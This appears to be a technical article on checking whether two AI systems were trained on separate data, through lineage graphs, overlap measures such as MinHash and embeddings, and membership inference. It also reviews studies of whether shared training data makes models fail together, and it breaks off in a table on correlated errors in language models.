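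The well-documented first-stage Tulu 3 mixture allows one rough check of the graph, which lists 18 direct sources for it, while Ai2 names 19 components. The two lists could still differ in their details, but the similar counts suggest that the agents trace sources well when a dataset's makers have documented them fully.

Other entries look less reliable. FineWeb has 111 direct sources in the graph, more than any other dataset, although it draws only on Common Crawl. It uses 96 Common Crawl snapshots, so perhaps the agents counted each one as a source and included some from later releases. If so, an engineer who read the graph literally would conclude that FineWeb is the most varied dataset in it.

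The graph also dates FineWeb to September 2021, although its makers described it in 2024 and used snapshots from that year. The program discards sources dated later than the datasets derived from them, so with this wrong date it could reject real sources of FineWeb from 2022 or 2023 and accept FineWeb as an ancestor of a dataset that predates it.

Four large collections (FineWeb, xP3, the Aya collection and P3) have 314 direct sources between them, almost a third of all the links in the graph. Any statistic about the whole graph therefore depends heavily on how the agents listed the contents of these four datasets.

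Some of the roots seem to derive from earlier datasets. Li and colleagues list 31 roots that they used to build a new dataset. The names of three of these, GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, openr1_hard and nemotron_science_lf_filtered, suggest cleaned, selected and filtered versions of earlier datasets. Another root, Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, also appears in the table of datasets whose duplicates supposedly come from overlapping sources. A root has no sources that could overlap, so one of the two entries must be wrong or incomplete.

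Li and colleagues used the 31 roots to get varied material, since they regard roots as independent sources of knowledge. Of the roots' roughly 8.7 million records, 570,000 were left after the team removed non-English records, very long or short ones, and exact and near duplicates. The counts don't show how many of the removed records were duplicates, or how many of those matched a record in another root. But the team expected some overlap between roots and filtered for it, which is a good reason not to treat two roots as separate data.

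One dataset can also appear under two names. In the published diagram of OpenHermes-2.5's ancestors, "oasst1" and "openassistant" are separate nodes, although both names appear to refer to the OpenAssistant conversations. If the program traces one dataset to "oasst1" and another to "openassistant", it will miss their common ancestor.

The earlier graph has similar problems. *OpenDataArena* reports 435 direct and indirect sources for one dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, but the whole graph has only 411 different datasets. The larger number presumably includes some ancestors more than once, once for each path that leads to them.

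The graphs are still useful. Each listed link comes with its evidence, so an engineer who finds a common ancestor can confirm it within minutes by reading the documents. Missing links are a harder problem because there is nothing to check.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

The depth of a dataset's lineage is usually defined as the number of links in the longest chain leading back from it. Li and colleagues report an average depth of 2.92 for mathematics datasets and 1.05 for general ones, with a maximum of 9. They take this to mean that makers of mathematics datasets repeatedly refine the same material, while makers of general datasets gather material from a wide range of sources. Other studies report very different depths.

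| Study | Starting points | Entries found | Average depth | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2,406 datasets | 2,474 datasets | 2 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 83 datasets | 430 datasets | 2.92 (mathematics), 1.05 (general) | 9 |
| *OpenDataArena* | 70 datasets | 411 datasets | 5.18 (mathematics), 4.83 (general) | 11 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3,612 datasets | 17,429 entries of all kinds | 2.22 | 16 |

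The sharpest conflict is with Ma and colleagues, who found only 68 links between datasets, all in graphs of depth 2, and concluded that "no datasets evolve multiple times". That cannot be right, because CodeAlpaca passed through several datasets before reaching Tulu 3.

Ma and colleagues were probably counting which datasets belong to which "collections", rather than which datasets were derived from others. They describe their links in terms of these collections, most of which contain a single dataset. The largest, "Tulu 3 Datasets", has 32 members. Such a list has two levels, the collection and its members, so its depth would be 2 whatever the history of the datasets inside it. Li and colleagues, who also read the papers and cards, give the Tulu 3 mixture a depth of 8. Ma and colleagues, however, blame unclear documentation for how few links they found.

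The two graphs from the Shanghai laboratory also differ, although they were built with similar methods a few months apart. Li and colleagues probably averaged over every dataset, including the roots, which have a depth of zero. Roots make up 38% of their mathematics datasets and 68% of their general ones. Without the roots, the average depths would be about 4.7 and 3.3, closer to the *OpenDataArena* figures.

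If so, much of the contrast between mathematics and general data comes from the many roots that collections such as FineWeb added to the graph. The average of 1.05 does not show that a typical general dataset has only one generation behind it.

Even the maximum depth of 9, for a dataset called OmniThought, seems too low by the study's own evidence. Li and colleagues list OmniThought as a source of OmniThought-0528, which should therefore have a depth of at least 10. *OpenDataArena* gives it a depth of 11.

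Kim and colleagues include models and software, which can make chains longer, and exclude datasets with no dependencies from the average. Depth also depends on how copies are treated. One of the four links on the longer route from CodeAlpaca to CodeFeedback is only a repost under a slightly different name, so merging the copies would make the graph one level shallower.

Depth figures are therefore hard to compare between studies, and a low figure doesn't show that a dataset has a simple history. They are more useful for showing how far back an engineer may have to look. Checking only the sources named on the dataset card covers one link, while some documented chains have ten or more.

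### When the search finds no common ancestor

All these systems rely on documents. If one finds no common ancestor for two training sets, this means only that its agents found no written record of one.

The agents often find no sources at all. Of the 3,612 datasets that Kim and colleagues started from, 1,526 (42%) had no dependencies in the graph. Some of these may be original, but Kim and colleagues note that datasets with no information about how they were made are "not rare", and the graph does not distinguish original datasets from undocumented ones. The same effect appears in the model study, *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, which traced 465 ancestors for Nemotron-3-Super but only 17 for DR Tulu. It attributes small counts like DR Tulu's to the lack of public records for much of the earlier material.

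A search's rules can hide an ancestor even when the datasets are well documented. The program Li and colleagues used stops tracing when it reaches a dataset released before 2020. They studied only text, but suppose the same rule were applied to images. If one team built a dataset from COCO (2014) and another built one from Visual Genome (2016), the program would stop at those two and report no common ancestor, even though COCO and Visual Genome share photographs.

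Misses also compound along a chain. If two datasets are each two links away from a shared ancestor, the agents must find all four links to discover it. If they find each link 81% of the time and their misses are independent, they will find all four only about 43% of the time. At the lawyers' score of 64%, this falls to about 17%. These numbers are rough, because the test scores are not exact miss rates and two datasets may be connected by more than one route. Undocumented links would make the result worse.

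If a search has a 43% chance of finding a real common ancestor, finding none is only weak evidence against shared ancestry. An engineer who initially put the probability of shared ancestry at 50% should still put it at about 36%.

The graphs cover popular public datasets and their sources, which also limits their use for many safety systems. A company that collected or bought its own images for a pedestrian detector may have published nothing about them, so the agents would have nothing to read. A search would be more informative if both suppliers gave the agents their internal records, including purchase contracts, download logs and the scripts that assembled each dataset.

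## Searching data and trained models for shared content

An engineer who can read both training sets can search them for shared material. This search needs no documentation, so it can find links that a lineage graph misses. If a supplier provides only a trained model, the engineer has to look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour, which is much less reliable.

### Measuring overlap

Two formulas measure the overlap between datasets A and B:

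Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here |A| is the number of different records in A, A ∩ B is the set of records in both datasets, and A ∪ B is the set of records in at least one of them.

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 records lies wholly inside a set of 5 million. The Jaccard similarity is 50,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.01, which looks like almost no overlap. But the containment of the small dataset in the large one is 1, so a channel trained on the small dataset shares all its training records with a channel trained on the large one. The containment of the large dataset in the small one is only 0.01. An engineer checking a separation claim therefore needs containment in both directions.

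The result also depends on what counts as a record. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared collections of human ratings of image captions. The training set of one collection, Spica, contains 68.4% of the individual ratings in the test set of another, Polaris, but only 32% of the image-caption pairs, because the shared pairs are the ones that several people had rated.

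### Exact matches

A hash function turns a record into a short code. Identical records always have the same code and different records almost never do, so a program can find copies among billions of records by comparing codes. This works even if people have renamed, filtered or merged the datasets many times.

A single changed character or pixel produces a different code, so it matters which part of the record the engineer hashes. If a photograph has been relabelled, hashing the image alone will still match it to the original, but hashing the complete record won't. Similarly, hashing only the questions can reveal a dataset whose makers kept old questions and generated new answers. Zhang and colleagues found that almost half of the samples in Composite, an older benchmark, show an image that is also in Spica's training data, but only one of those samples also has the same caption.

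Hashing whole documents misses test questions quoted in longer web pages. Developers can find them by searching for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes searching for any 8-gram that also occurs in a benchmark. Developers can also use a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in a text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used one to find long identical passages.

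### Near-copies of text

MinHash, the usual method for finding near-copies, works in four steps.

1. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, called shingles.
2. It applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value equals the Jaccard similarity of their sets of shingles.
3. It repeats this with about a hundred other hash functions. The share of smallest values that agree is an estimate of the similarity.
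4. It divides the values into bands, and treats two documents as a candidate pair if they agree on every value in at least one band.

The last step is needed because a billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. If two documents have similarity s, they agree on all r values in a band with probability s^r. They fail to agree on any of b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the program catches the pair with probability

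1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 16 bands of 8 values, it catches pairs of similarity 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with probability of about 0.06, 0.61 and over 0.999.

Similarity falls quickly as people edit a text. A 100-word document has 96 five-word shingles. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, which lowers the similarity to about 0.90. Replacing four words that are far apart lowers it to about 0.66, and the program would miss the pair more than half the time.

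The formula is also useful for checking published settings. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes 9,000 hashes in 20 buckets (bands) of 450. As written, these settings would catch only about 20% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99. The 20 and 450 are probably swapped, since 450 buckets of 20 would catch over 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

Candidate pairs are not always near-copies. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) used 14 bands of 8 values to compare a German web corpus with three others, then calculated the exact similarity of 53,490 candidate pairs whose texts were not identical. Depending on the comparison, only 19% to 67% of these pairs had a similarity of at least 0.8. A published rate of candidate matches can therefore overstate the number of near-copies, even though the method also misses some.

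MinHash compares whole documents, so it is poor at finding a short text inside a long one. If a 5,000-word web page includes a complete 100-word question, the Jaccard similarity of the two is about 0.02, although the containment of the question in the page is 1. An n-gram search would easily find the question.

### Embeddings and altered images

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or an image, so that similar items have similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can find a paraphrase that shares no long run of words with the original, and sometimes a translation. It also returns many texts that are only about the same topic, so the matches need a second check.

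For images, perceptual hashing takes less computation. It typically shrinks the picture, removes the colour and encodes the broad pattern of light and dark. The hash usually changes little when an image is resized or compressed. A mirrored or rotated copy has a different pattern, so the program has to search for those versions separately. That would have mattered for the brain scans described earlier, because many of the copies were mirrored. Developers can also train a copy-detection model to give an image and its altered versions similar embeddings.

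General-purpose image embeddings can also find shared images, but the results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, altered 5,000 photographs and used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to search for the originals. CLIP was good at ranking the original first when the photograph had been cropped, flipped horizontally or resized.

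Their actual search for shared images also required a high similarity score. At 0.98, their threshold for identical images, the method recognised every unaltered photograph but only 8% of the altered ones. At 0.95, their threshold for near-identical images, it recognised 16% of the altered ones. They chose strict thresholds to avoid false matches, so their search would miss most copies altered in these ways.

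The table shows which operations on data each method can usually survive.

| Method | Usually finds | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of the whole record | Copies, subsets and merged records | Anything edited, including items with new labels or answers |
| Exact hash of the question or image alone | The same, plus relabelled items and old questions with new answers | Reworded questions and resized images |
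| N-gram or substring search | Quotations inside longer texts | Paraphrases and translations |
| MinHash | Lightly edited documents | Heavy rewriting, and short texts inside long ones |
| Text embeddings with a second check | Many paraphrases and some translations | Questions rewritten beyond recognition |
| Perceptual hash | Resized or compressed images | Mirrored, rotated or heavily cropped images |
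| Image copy detection | Many cropped or otherwise altered images | New photographs from the same source |

None of these methods can reliably connect an item that a model generated from seeds with the seeds themselves.

### Overlap between web corpora

Recent measurements find substantial overlap between many web corpora, including some whose makers used different crawlers.

| Comparison | Result | Method |
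|---|---|---|
| German web pages in RefinedGAW against FineWeb2 | 11.3% of the RefinedGAW pages have a candidate match | MinHash on five-word shingles, 14 bands of 8 |
| German PDFs in RefinedGAW against FinePDFs | 15.6% of the RefinedGAW PDFs have a candidate match | The same |
| Seven Arabic corpora pooled together | Removing near-copies cut the tokens by 41% | MinHash on five-character shingles, 14 bands of 8, threshold 0.8 |
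| DCLM against FineWeb-Edu | DCLM lost 13% of its tokens as near-copies | MinHash on 25-character shingles, 8 bands, threshold about 0.85 |

RefinedGAW comes from 26 crawls of German academic websites by a separate project, whereas FineWeb2 and FinePDFs come from Common Crawl. Idahl and colleagues conclude that RefinedGAW mostly adds new material, because 88% of its German documents have no candidate match in any of the three corpora. That is a fair conclusion for someone who wants more training data. But the other 12% matters for a claim that two systems were trained on separate data, because it shows that separate crawlers can collect some of the same pages.

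The Arabic figures come from *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, and the 41% also includes any repeats within a single corpus. The largest Arabic overlap the paper lists is 9.2 billion tokens, between C4 and CulturaX. The paper presents this as agreement between two independent teams, but it also mentions that CulturaX merges mC4, the multilingual version of C4, with another collection. The Arabic "C4" is presumably mC4, so much of this overlap would come from CulturaX's reuse of mC4 rather than from a second team choosing the same pages.

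The overlap between these two corpora is probably larger than 9.2 billion tokens. The ten Arabic pairs in the list add up to 28.7 billion, close to the 28.9 billion tokens that the paper reports in exactly two corpora. The list therefore seems to leave out documents found in three or more corpora, which account for another 24.8 billion.

The share of a corpus that survives deduplication can also be misleading, because it can depend on the order of processing. The program kept whichever copy it processed first, so a corpus processed early would lose few documents however much it shared with others. ArabicWeb24 kept 93.8% of its documents, which the paper takes as a sign of "highly unique content", but the paper also counts 10.3 million ArabicWeb24 documents, about 28% of the total, among those with a near-copy in another corpus.

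The same thing happened more openly when *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) merged four corpora. DCLM lost 502 billion of its 3,850 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contained shared documents too, but it lost no tokens because the team had decided to keep its copy of each one.

Comparing web addresses is a quicker way to estimate how much text two corpora share. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two versions of each of seven South Slavic web corpora and finds that the share of addresses the versions have in common correlates with their share of near-duplicate texts at 0.908. Seven pairs is a small sample, and all come from one project.

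Two corpora can also contain the same address but different texts, because web pages change. When Idahl and colleagues downloaded a sample of their archived pages again, most of the new texts differed a lot from the old ones. For pages outside the top tenth by quality score, the median similarity was only 0.278. An address in both corpora is good evidence of a common website, but the engineer still has to compare the texts.

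### Overlap between image datasets

Ramos and colleagues searched for well-known test images in LAION, a collection of about 407 million images and captions from Common Crawl. Counting every match with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.95, they found:

| Test images from | Share found in LAION |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

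TextCaps consists of OpenImages photographs with new captions, so the first two rows are not separate evidence. About 3% of the test images in each dataset had an identical copy in LAION. The other matches fell between 0.95 and 0.98, a range where the two images often show the same person or object in a different pose. Some of these are probably different photographs from the same occasion, and in those cases the datasets would share a source but not a record.

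False matches are also harder to avoid in a larger collection. In a test on Flickr30k, a threshold of 0.95 wrongly matched at most about two pairs in ten million. At that rate, comparing one test image with all of LAION would produce about 85 false matches. The real rate in LAION must have been much lower, since most test images had no match, but the Flickr30k test is too small to show that every match is genuine.

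The OpenImages training data also contains about 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images, by the 0.98 threshold. This is not very surprising, since both datasets come from Flickr. Two detectors, one trained on each dataset, would have some training photographs in common, even though neither dataset is known to derive from the other.

Copies of the same photograph can have conflicting labels. Ramos and colleagues found 789 images in ImageNet's validation set that were identical to an image in its training set, and 778 of them had a different label there. A search that compared labels as well as images would have missed those 778.

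Overlap between public image datasets can also be close to zero. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) compares ImageNet-21K (14.2 million images) with ten smaller datasets and reports no shared images for six of them, including Food-101 (101,000 images) and Places365 (1.8 million). The highest overlap was with a dataset of pet photographs, at 244 of 7,349 images (3.3%). A count of zero is less informative for CIFAR-10 because its images are only 32 pixels wide, and an exact comparison would not match them to full-size originals.

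In other cases, exact matching finds nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues repeated their search of the caption ratings with a looser rule that accepted re-encoded images and slightly different captions. The four largest overlaps each rose by less than one percentage point. The people who built these collections apparently passed on most of the material unchanged.

### What a content search misses

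Search tools are weakest at finding rewritten material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates" of test questions, which are items that look different from a test question but teach a model enough to answer it. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, then had a language model judge the closest matches.

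They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 75.9% of the problems they took from the competition site CodeForces. Olmo 3's developers had already screened this data for test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several published screening methods to the pairs they had confirmed:

| Screening method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
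|---|---|---|
| 50-character substring match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All the methods they tried | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Material that passes these filters can still affect a model. The researchers estimated that semantic duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 training items. When they trained models on data containing rewritten questions from the reasoning test MuSR at this rate, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR questions left out of the training data. In a separate experiment, training on non-duplicate texts with embeddings close to MuSR's barely changed the score.

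However, a semantic duplicate is weaker evidence of shared ancestry than a copied sentence. One of their examples is a pair of short programs that flatten a nested list. Thousands of programmers have probably written such a function independently. Their definition also includes training items that pose a more general task. That makes sense for judging whether a test is fair, but two datasets could contain many semantic duplicates of each other without having a common ancestor.

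Some developers now screen for rewritten questions as well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a process that combines embeddings with a judge model. The process removed 20,671 training samples (about 0.09% of the data) that matched 1,808 questions from 22 of 30 benchmarks. In two tests, the judge recognised 87.5% and 79.1% of the contaminated samples, so some rewritten questions probably remain.

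By contrast, the highest contamination rate in *K2-Horizon* is 0.026% of documents. This rate counts only matching runs of eight, and the report acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. The two figures are for different data and benchmarks, so they do not show which training set was cleaner.

A content search cannot detect that two datasets share a source if the items in them are different. If two suppliers each buy X-rays of different patients from the same hospital, an engineer would have to identify the hospital from purchase records or from metadata such as the scanner's serial number. Shared labelling rules are just as hard to detect when the items are different.

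### Corpora that look different

If two datasets have few records in common, an engineer might compare their general character instead, such as their topics, vocabulary and layout. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) provides strong evidence that a marked difference in character does not imply that the datasets came from different places.

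A small language model trained to identify which corpus a piece of text came from distinguished between C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb with 74.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 33.3%. All three corpora come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered them in similar ways. When choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was correct about 87% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers who tried the same task.

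The classifier used several kinds of clue. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, its accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4%. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts in three ways. Accuracy was 83.2% when the rewriting kept the original structure, but only 66.0% when they told the model to avoid most formatting. Some of what makes a corpus recognisable therefore comes from processing. DCLM, for example, has unusually many line breaks because of the program used to extract its text.

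Every page in FineWeb-Edu comes from FineWeb, yet the classifier sorted text from FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM with 85.2% accuracy, because the educational filter had left FineWeb-Edu with a different mix of topics. A supplier who shows that two training sets are easy to tell apart has therefore not shown whether one came from the other.

Researchers have found similar differences between image collections. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to recognise which dataset a photograph came from, and Mansour and Heckel built on this line of work. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the task with much larger collections, including DataComp and LAION, which both consist of images and captions from Common Crawl.

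### When only the model is available

Suppliers often refuse to share training data but agree to provide the trained model. In that case, membership inference can be used to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to do better on examples they have already seen, so the simplest test compares how well the model predicts the record with how well it predicts similar records that were definitely not in the training data.

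This test requires the model's probabilities, or enough of its output to estimate them. It also assumes that the model memorised something about the record, which is more likely for a small dataset that the developers used many times than for one web page among billions. On large language models, tests of single records have often been barely better than guessing when the two groups of records were comparable.

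Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records to test whether a model was trained on a dataset as a whole. Suppose that training on a record raises its score by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to identify any single record. If the tester compares 10,000 records from the suspected dataset with 10,000 comparable ones that the model has never seen, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014. The expected difference of 0.05 is about 3.5 standard errors, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

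The calculation requires that the two groups differ only in membership. Any other difference of 0.05 standard deviations, such as newer dates or shorter texts, would produce the same result in a model that had never seen the data. In Mansour and Heckel's experiments, a classifier could usually tell C4 from FineWeb, so text from one is a poor control for the other. The safest control is a random part of the same dataset that its owner set aside before anyone trained on it, but many owners have not kept one.

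An engineer could check a separation claim by testing the first supplier's model for signs that it memorised the second supplier's training data, using records the second supplier had set aside from training as the control. A clear positive result would be strong evidence against the claim, although the model might have learned from near-copies or a common ancestor rather than the dataset itself. A negative result would be much weaker evidence for the claim, since the model could have learned from the data without memorising enough for the test to detect.

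A negative result is even weaker evidence if the shared text may have been rewritten. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that tests of memorisation usually depend on matching text and are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates, so they searched open training data instead. The developers of Nemotron 3.5 searched the training data and also used a method called CoDeC to probe the trained model for traces of benchmarks. All of these model tests need a suspected dataset to start with, so they cannot reveal an ancestor that nobody has thought of.

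Text generated by a model can also indicate what data it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel found that a classifier trained on the original corpora could also recognise text from models trained on those corpora. For a model trained on several known sources, they used this to estimate how much of each source was in the training data. They also found that GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's answers to OpenHermes prompts were unusually hard to tell apart, and suggest that DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers to those prompts.

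This similarity in style is a reason to ask DeepSeek about its data, but two models could also write alike because their developers wanted the same style. A difference in style is no stronger as evidence that two models were trained on separate data. The method can tell a model trained on C4 from one trained on FineWeb, although both datasets contain pages from Common Crawl.

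## Experiments on whether shared data makes models fail together

To find out whether shared training data makes two models fail together, researchers train the models, test them on the same inputs and count the inputs on which both fail.

Suppose each channel fails on a share p of inputs, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. Both channels then fail on this share of inputs:

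p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two channels each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 600 inputs in a million, so the second channel catches only 40% of the first one's failures.

### Image classifiers trained on separate halves

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, trained pairs of small neural networks on two standard image datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and machines). They trained the two networks in each pair on either the same images or separate halves of the training set. The two networks either had the same architecture or differed by one extra layer, and they used either the same rule or different rules for setting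 their random initial weights. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times, and the table shows four of these combinations.

| What the two networks shared | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and initial-weight rule | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
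| Architecture and initial-weight rule, but not data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of the three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture or the initial-weight rule made almost no difference. Separate data lowered the correlation, but it stayed far above zero.

The accuracy figures complicate this result. According to the paper, every network trained on half of the data to keep the comparison fair, so a network's accuracy should not depend on whether its partner trained on the same half. But the networks with shared data were about 1.5 points more accurate on letters and 6 points more accurate on photographs, so they may have trained on more images.

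A lower correlation does not always mean fewer joint failures. By the formula above, both networks failed on the same letters about 6.5% of the time, whether or not they had shared their data. On photographs, they failed together about 22% of the time with shared data and 26% with separate data. Training on separate halves made the failures less alike, but the networks also failed more often, which cancelled the benefit on letters and outweighed it on photographs.

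Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train two networks to be independent, by penalising each for favouring the other's wrong answers. A heavy penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. With a lighter penalty, the correlation was around 0.5 and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%.

They then sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain eighth of the letters, the lighter penalty reduced the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07, the lowest figure in that test. In the five most confident groups, the correlation was still 0.90 or higher. It fell only from 0.33 to 0.21 in the most uncertain group of photographs. Even 0.07 is not close to independence for a safety system. If each channel failed once in a thousand inputs, that correlation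 would make joint failures about 70 times as common as independence predicts.

Giving the networks different views reduced shared failures more. Five networks each learned to recognise three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation between their failures was 0.24. For five networks trained in the ordinary way on the same images of letters, it was 0.67. The comparison is rough, because the digit networks did a different task and were much less accurate (70% to 82%). It may still mean that the input a channel receives in use matters more than the examples it was trained on.

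An earlier paper, *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020), tested whether networks that learned to read digits from the same 60,000 images make the same mistakes. A fully connected network misread 160 of the 10,000 test digits, and a convolutional network misread 42. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread fewer than one digit on average. The published rates imply that both misread 25, and that they gave the same wrong answer on 19 of those. A system that accepted an answer whenever the two networks agreed would have accepted all 19 errors.

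Doran and Reif also trained two copies of a convolutional network on separate halves of the images. Adding the copies' outputs gave an accuracy of 99.57%, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. They did not report how often the two copies failed together, so this test does not show whether separate data helped.

### Different methods and different datasets

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, compares much larger image models that differed in their settings, architectures, training methods or datasets. The more two models differed in how they were trained, the less correlated their errors were. Two models that each scored about 76.5% on ImageNet could reach 83.4% when combined.

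Combining models trained on different datasets brought bigger gains than combining models that differed only in their random initial weights. But the best model to combine with ResNet-50, a standard network, was a version of CLIP, which learned from captions instead of fixed labels. CLIP's images, labels and training method all differ from ResNet-50's, so this pairing can't show how much of the gain came from the data.

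Several related studies measure error consistency, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet. Errors were most consistent between networks from the same architecture family, but they were also very consistent between families. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that models trained mainly on unlabelled images fail on the same images as models trained with labels. Errors overlapped as much between the two kinds of model as within each kind.

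In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), κ was around 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. Changing the architecture had about the same effect as allowing small random variations in the graphics processors' calculations. The paper attributes this to the images, most of which were either easy for every model or too hard for all of them.

Changing the training images had a clearer effect. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compares two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks. The two copies' errors were less consistent with each other than those of ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16, when both were trained on ordinary ImageNet.

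Every picture in Stylized-ImageNet began as an ImageNet photograph, so a lineage graph would show complete shared ancestry for the pair with the less similar errors. Changes made to the records in a derived dataset can affect joint failure more than the origin of those records does.

### Whether the same people suffer the errors

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, came closer to isolating the effect of shared records. They asked whether systems trained on the same data make errors on the same people. Their measure divides the share of people whom every model gets wrong by the share expected if the models' errors were independent, so a value above 1 means that the errors fall on the same people more often than they would by chance.

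The researchers used German credit records, a US census survey and a third dataset. For each person in the census survey, one model predicted employment, another income relative to the poverty line and a third health insurance. The models either all learned from the same n people or each learned from a different group of n people in the same dataset. They repeated this with four types of model and averaged the results of 25 runs at each sample size.

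Models trained on shared data had nearly the same error rates as models trained on separate data, so testing each model on its own would not have revealed any difference. But models that had learned from the same people generally failed on the same test subjects more often. There were exceptions, including parts of the census results where the models with separate data had at least as many joint failures. The difference also shrank as the samples grew. In the census data, the effect was visible for individuals but hardly at all for racial groups, so comparing error rates by group would have missed it.

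This design avoids the accuracy problem in the study by Gottschalk and colleagues and closely matches the definition of shared records. However, the models did different tasks, so they shared people but not labels. Redundant channels do the same task and might share more errors. The separate samples also came from the same survey, so both arrangements had a common source.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They trained classifiers to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built on the foundation model CLIP had fewer joint failures, relative to chance, than classifiers trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

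Joint failures were also more common when the researchers left the foundation model's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. In the language tests, however, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same results as retraining all of them. The share of weights two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they share.

The 2022 paper's results support the idea that shared training data leads systems to exclude the same people, with exceptions, but its results for shared foundation models were mixed. Researchers still cite it for the broader conclusion that either one has this effect, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) does.

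### Later work on image and tabular models

*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) tests models of different architectures on CIFAR-10. Pairs that had learned many of the same features (the patterns a network responds to) tended to share many errors. But some pairs with few features in common still made similar mistakes, so two models can apparently make the same error in different ways.

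In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who worked for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, kept the dataset fixed and varied the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images and 500 test images, two methods based on decision trees had highly correlated errors, as did two convolutional networks. The networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models. All of these models had learned from the same images, so shared data does not by itself produce a high correlation.

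In another test, Li, Sarna and Lin removed a different input from each of eight models that predicted Californian house prices. All eight models' errors were still moderately or strongly correlated. The paper lists shared training datasets among the conditions that make joint errors most serious, but these tests had no comparison group of models trained on separate data, so we can't tell from them how much the sharing contributed.

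### Language models that give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues at Cornell University used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often language models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
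|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
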